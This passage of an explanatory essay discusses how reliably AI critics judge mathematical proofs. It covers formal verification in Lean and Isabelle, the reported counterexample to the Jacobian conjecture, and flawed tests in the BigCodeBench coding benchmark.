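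| Sun's method | 0 | 3 | 18 |

All three ordinary critics accepted a flawed proof by Aletheia, a mathematical agent that wrote nine of the valid proofs. They also rejected valid proofs for gaps that weren't there or for using standard notation.

Sun's method caught the one flawed proof that reading sentence by sentence missed, but it also rejected one more valid proof, so the two methods tie overall. With so few proofs, a difference of one could be luck. Sun's method also rejects proofs for lack of progress, which tends to make it stricter. That is sensible when accepting a flawed proof is worse than rejecting a valid one.

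Some of the critic's rejections are debatable. It rejected two valid proofs because they divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the stated conditions allow to be zero. Experts in the area assume that these entries are positive, but a reader who wanted every condition stated would side with the critic.

Changing the prompt's wording worked better than any of these methods. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find flaws or significant gaps, instead of asking whether the proof was correct, it correctly judged all 21 proofs. Sun suspects the model had learned from public discussion of the FirstProof problems. Other recent models could have had the same advantage, although Sun discarded runs whose logs showed direct exposure to such material.

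A critic that has followed a proof through several drafts may also become too lenient. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent that works on open mathematical problems and has critics review its drafts. On one problem, a critic that remembered the earlier rounds accepted seven incomplete versions, while a critic that started fresh each round rejected all seven. Human referees also found the solution incomplete.

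The critics in *ProofCouncil* blocked wrong solutions to most of the problems but failed badly on two. They rejected one solution at every stage, although the referees found it correct apart from minor revisions. They accepted another that depended on a technical claim its references did not prove. GPT-5.5-Pro later read that second proof and identified the weak point, but rated the proof as needing only minor revisions. It identified how much was missing only after it had seen a human solution.

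### Answers that carry their own check

Some answers need no critic's opinion at all. If a model claims that 8,051 = 83 × 97, one multiplication settles the matter.

A program can check even a long argument if it is written as a formal proof. In a language such as Lean or Isabelle, the program checks that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It rejects a proof with a missing step whether a weak or a strong model wrote it.

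A striking recent case is the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. It concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The derivatives of this map form a table with rows (1, 2y) and (0, 1), whose determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. Another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting y² from the first coordinate. The conjecture held that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the original. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains that such a determinant means the map can be undone near each point. The conjecture made the stronger claim that the map can be undone everywhere at once.

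One map can refute the conjecture. A reader calculates the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then checks that the map sends two different points to the same place and so has no inverse. With three variables, that takes nine derivatives, one determinant and two substitutions.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a map in three variables found with the model Claude Fable. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from the social media post that broke the news. Readers didn't have to trust the post, because they could check the map themselves. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short computer program that does so.

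Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) soon verified the map in Isabelle. Their paper, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, reports that a Lean verification appeared on the day of the announcement.

A model that relied on its memory would have got this wrong. John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude, shortly after the counterexample was announced, what mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. Cook had not shown Claude the map, and a critic that had the map could do the calculation without knowing about the announcement.

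Marro and colleagues point out that translating an ordinary proof into a formal language can take more work than writing the proof, and that many tasks have no formal version. They also argue that a formal proof too long for people to read would force them to trust the model that wrote it. That objection is weaker, because the program that checks the proof doesn't rely on trust in its author and can check lines that nobody has read. People still have to read the statement being proved to make sure it means what they intended.

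The same problem arises with programs and their tests. Elasky and colleagues had models review BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the models flagged problems in the instructions or tests of 57% of them. One task was to produce a series of dates from a start date to an end date, including both. There are ten dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine, so programs that followed the instructions failed.

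The Jacobian conjecture was easy to settle because it was false and one counterexample was enough to show this. If it had been true, the same model would have needed a general proof, possibly a very long one. Critics would have had to judge that proof step by step unless it was formal.
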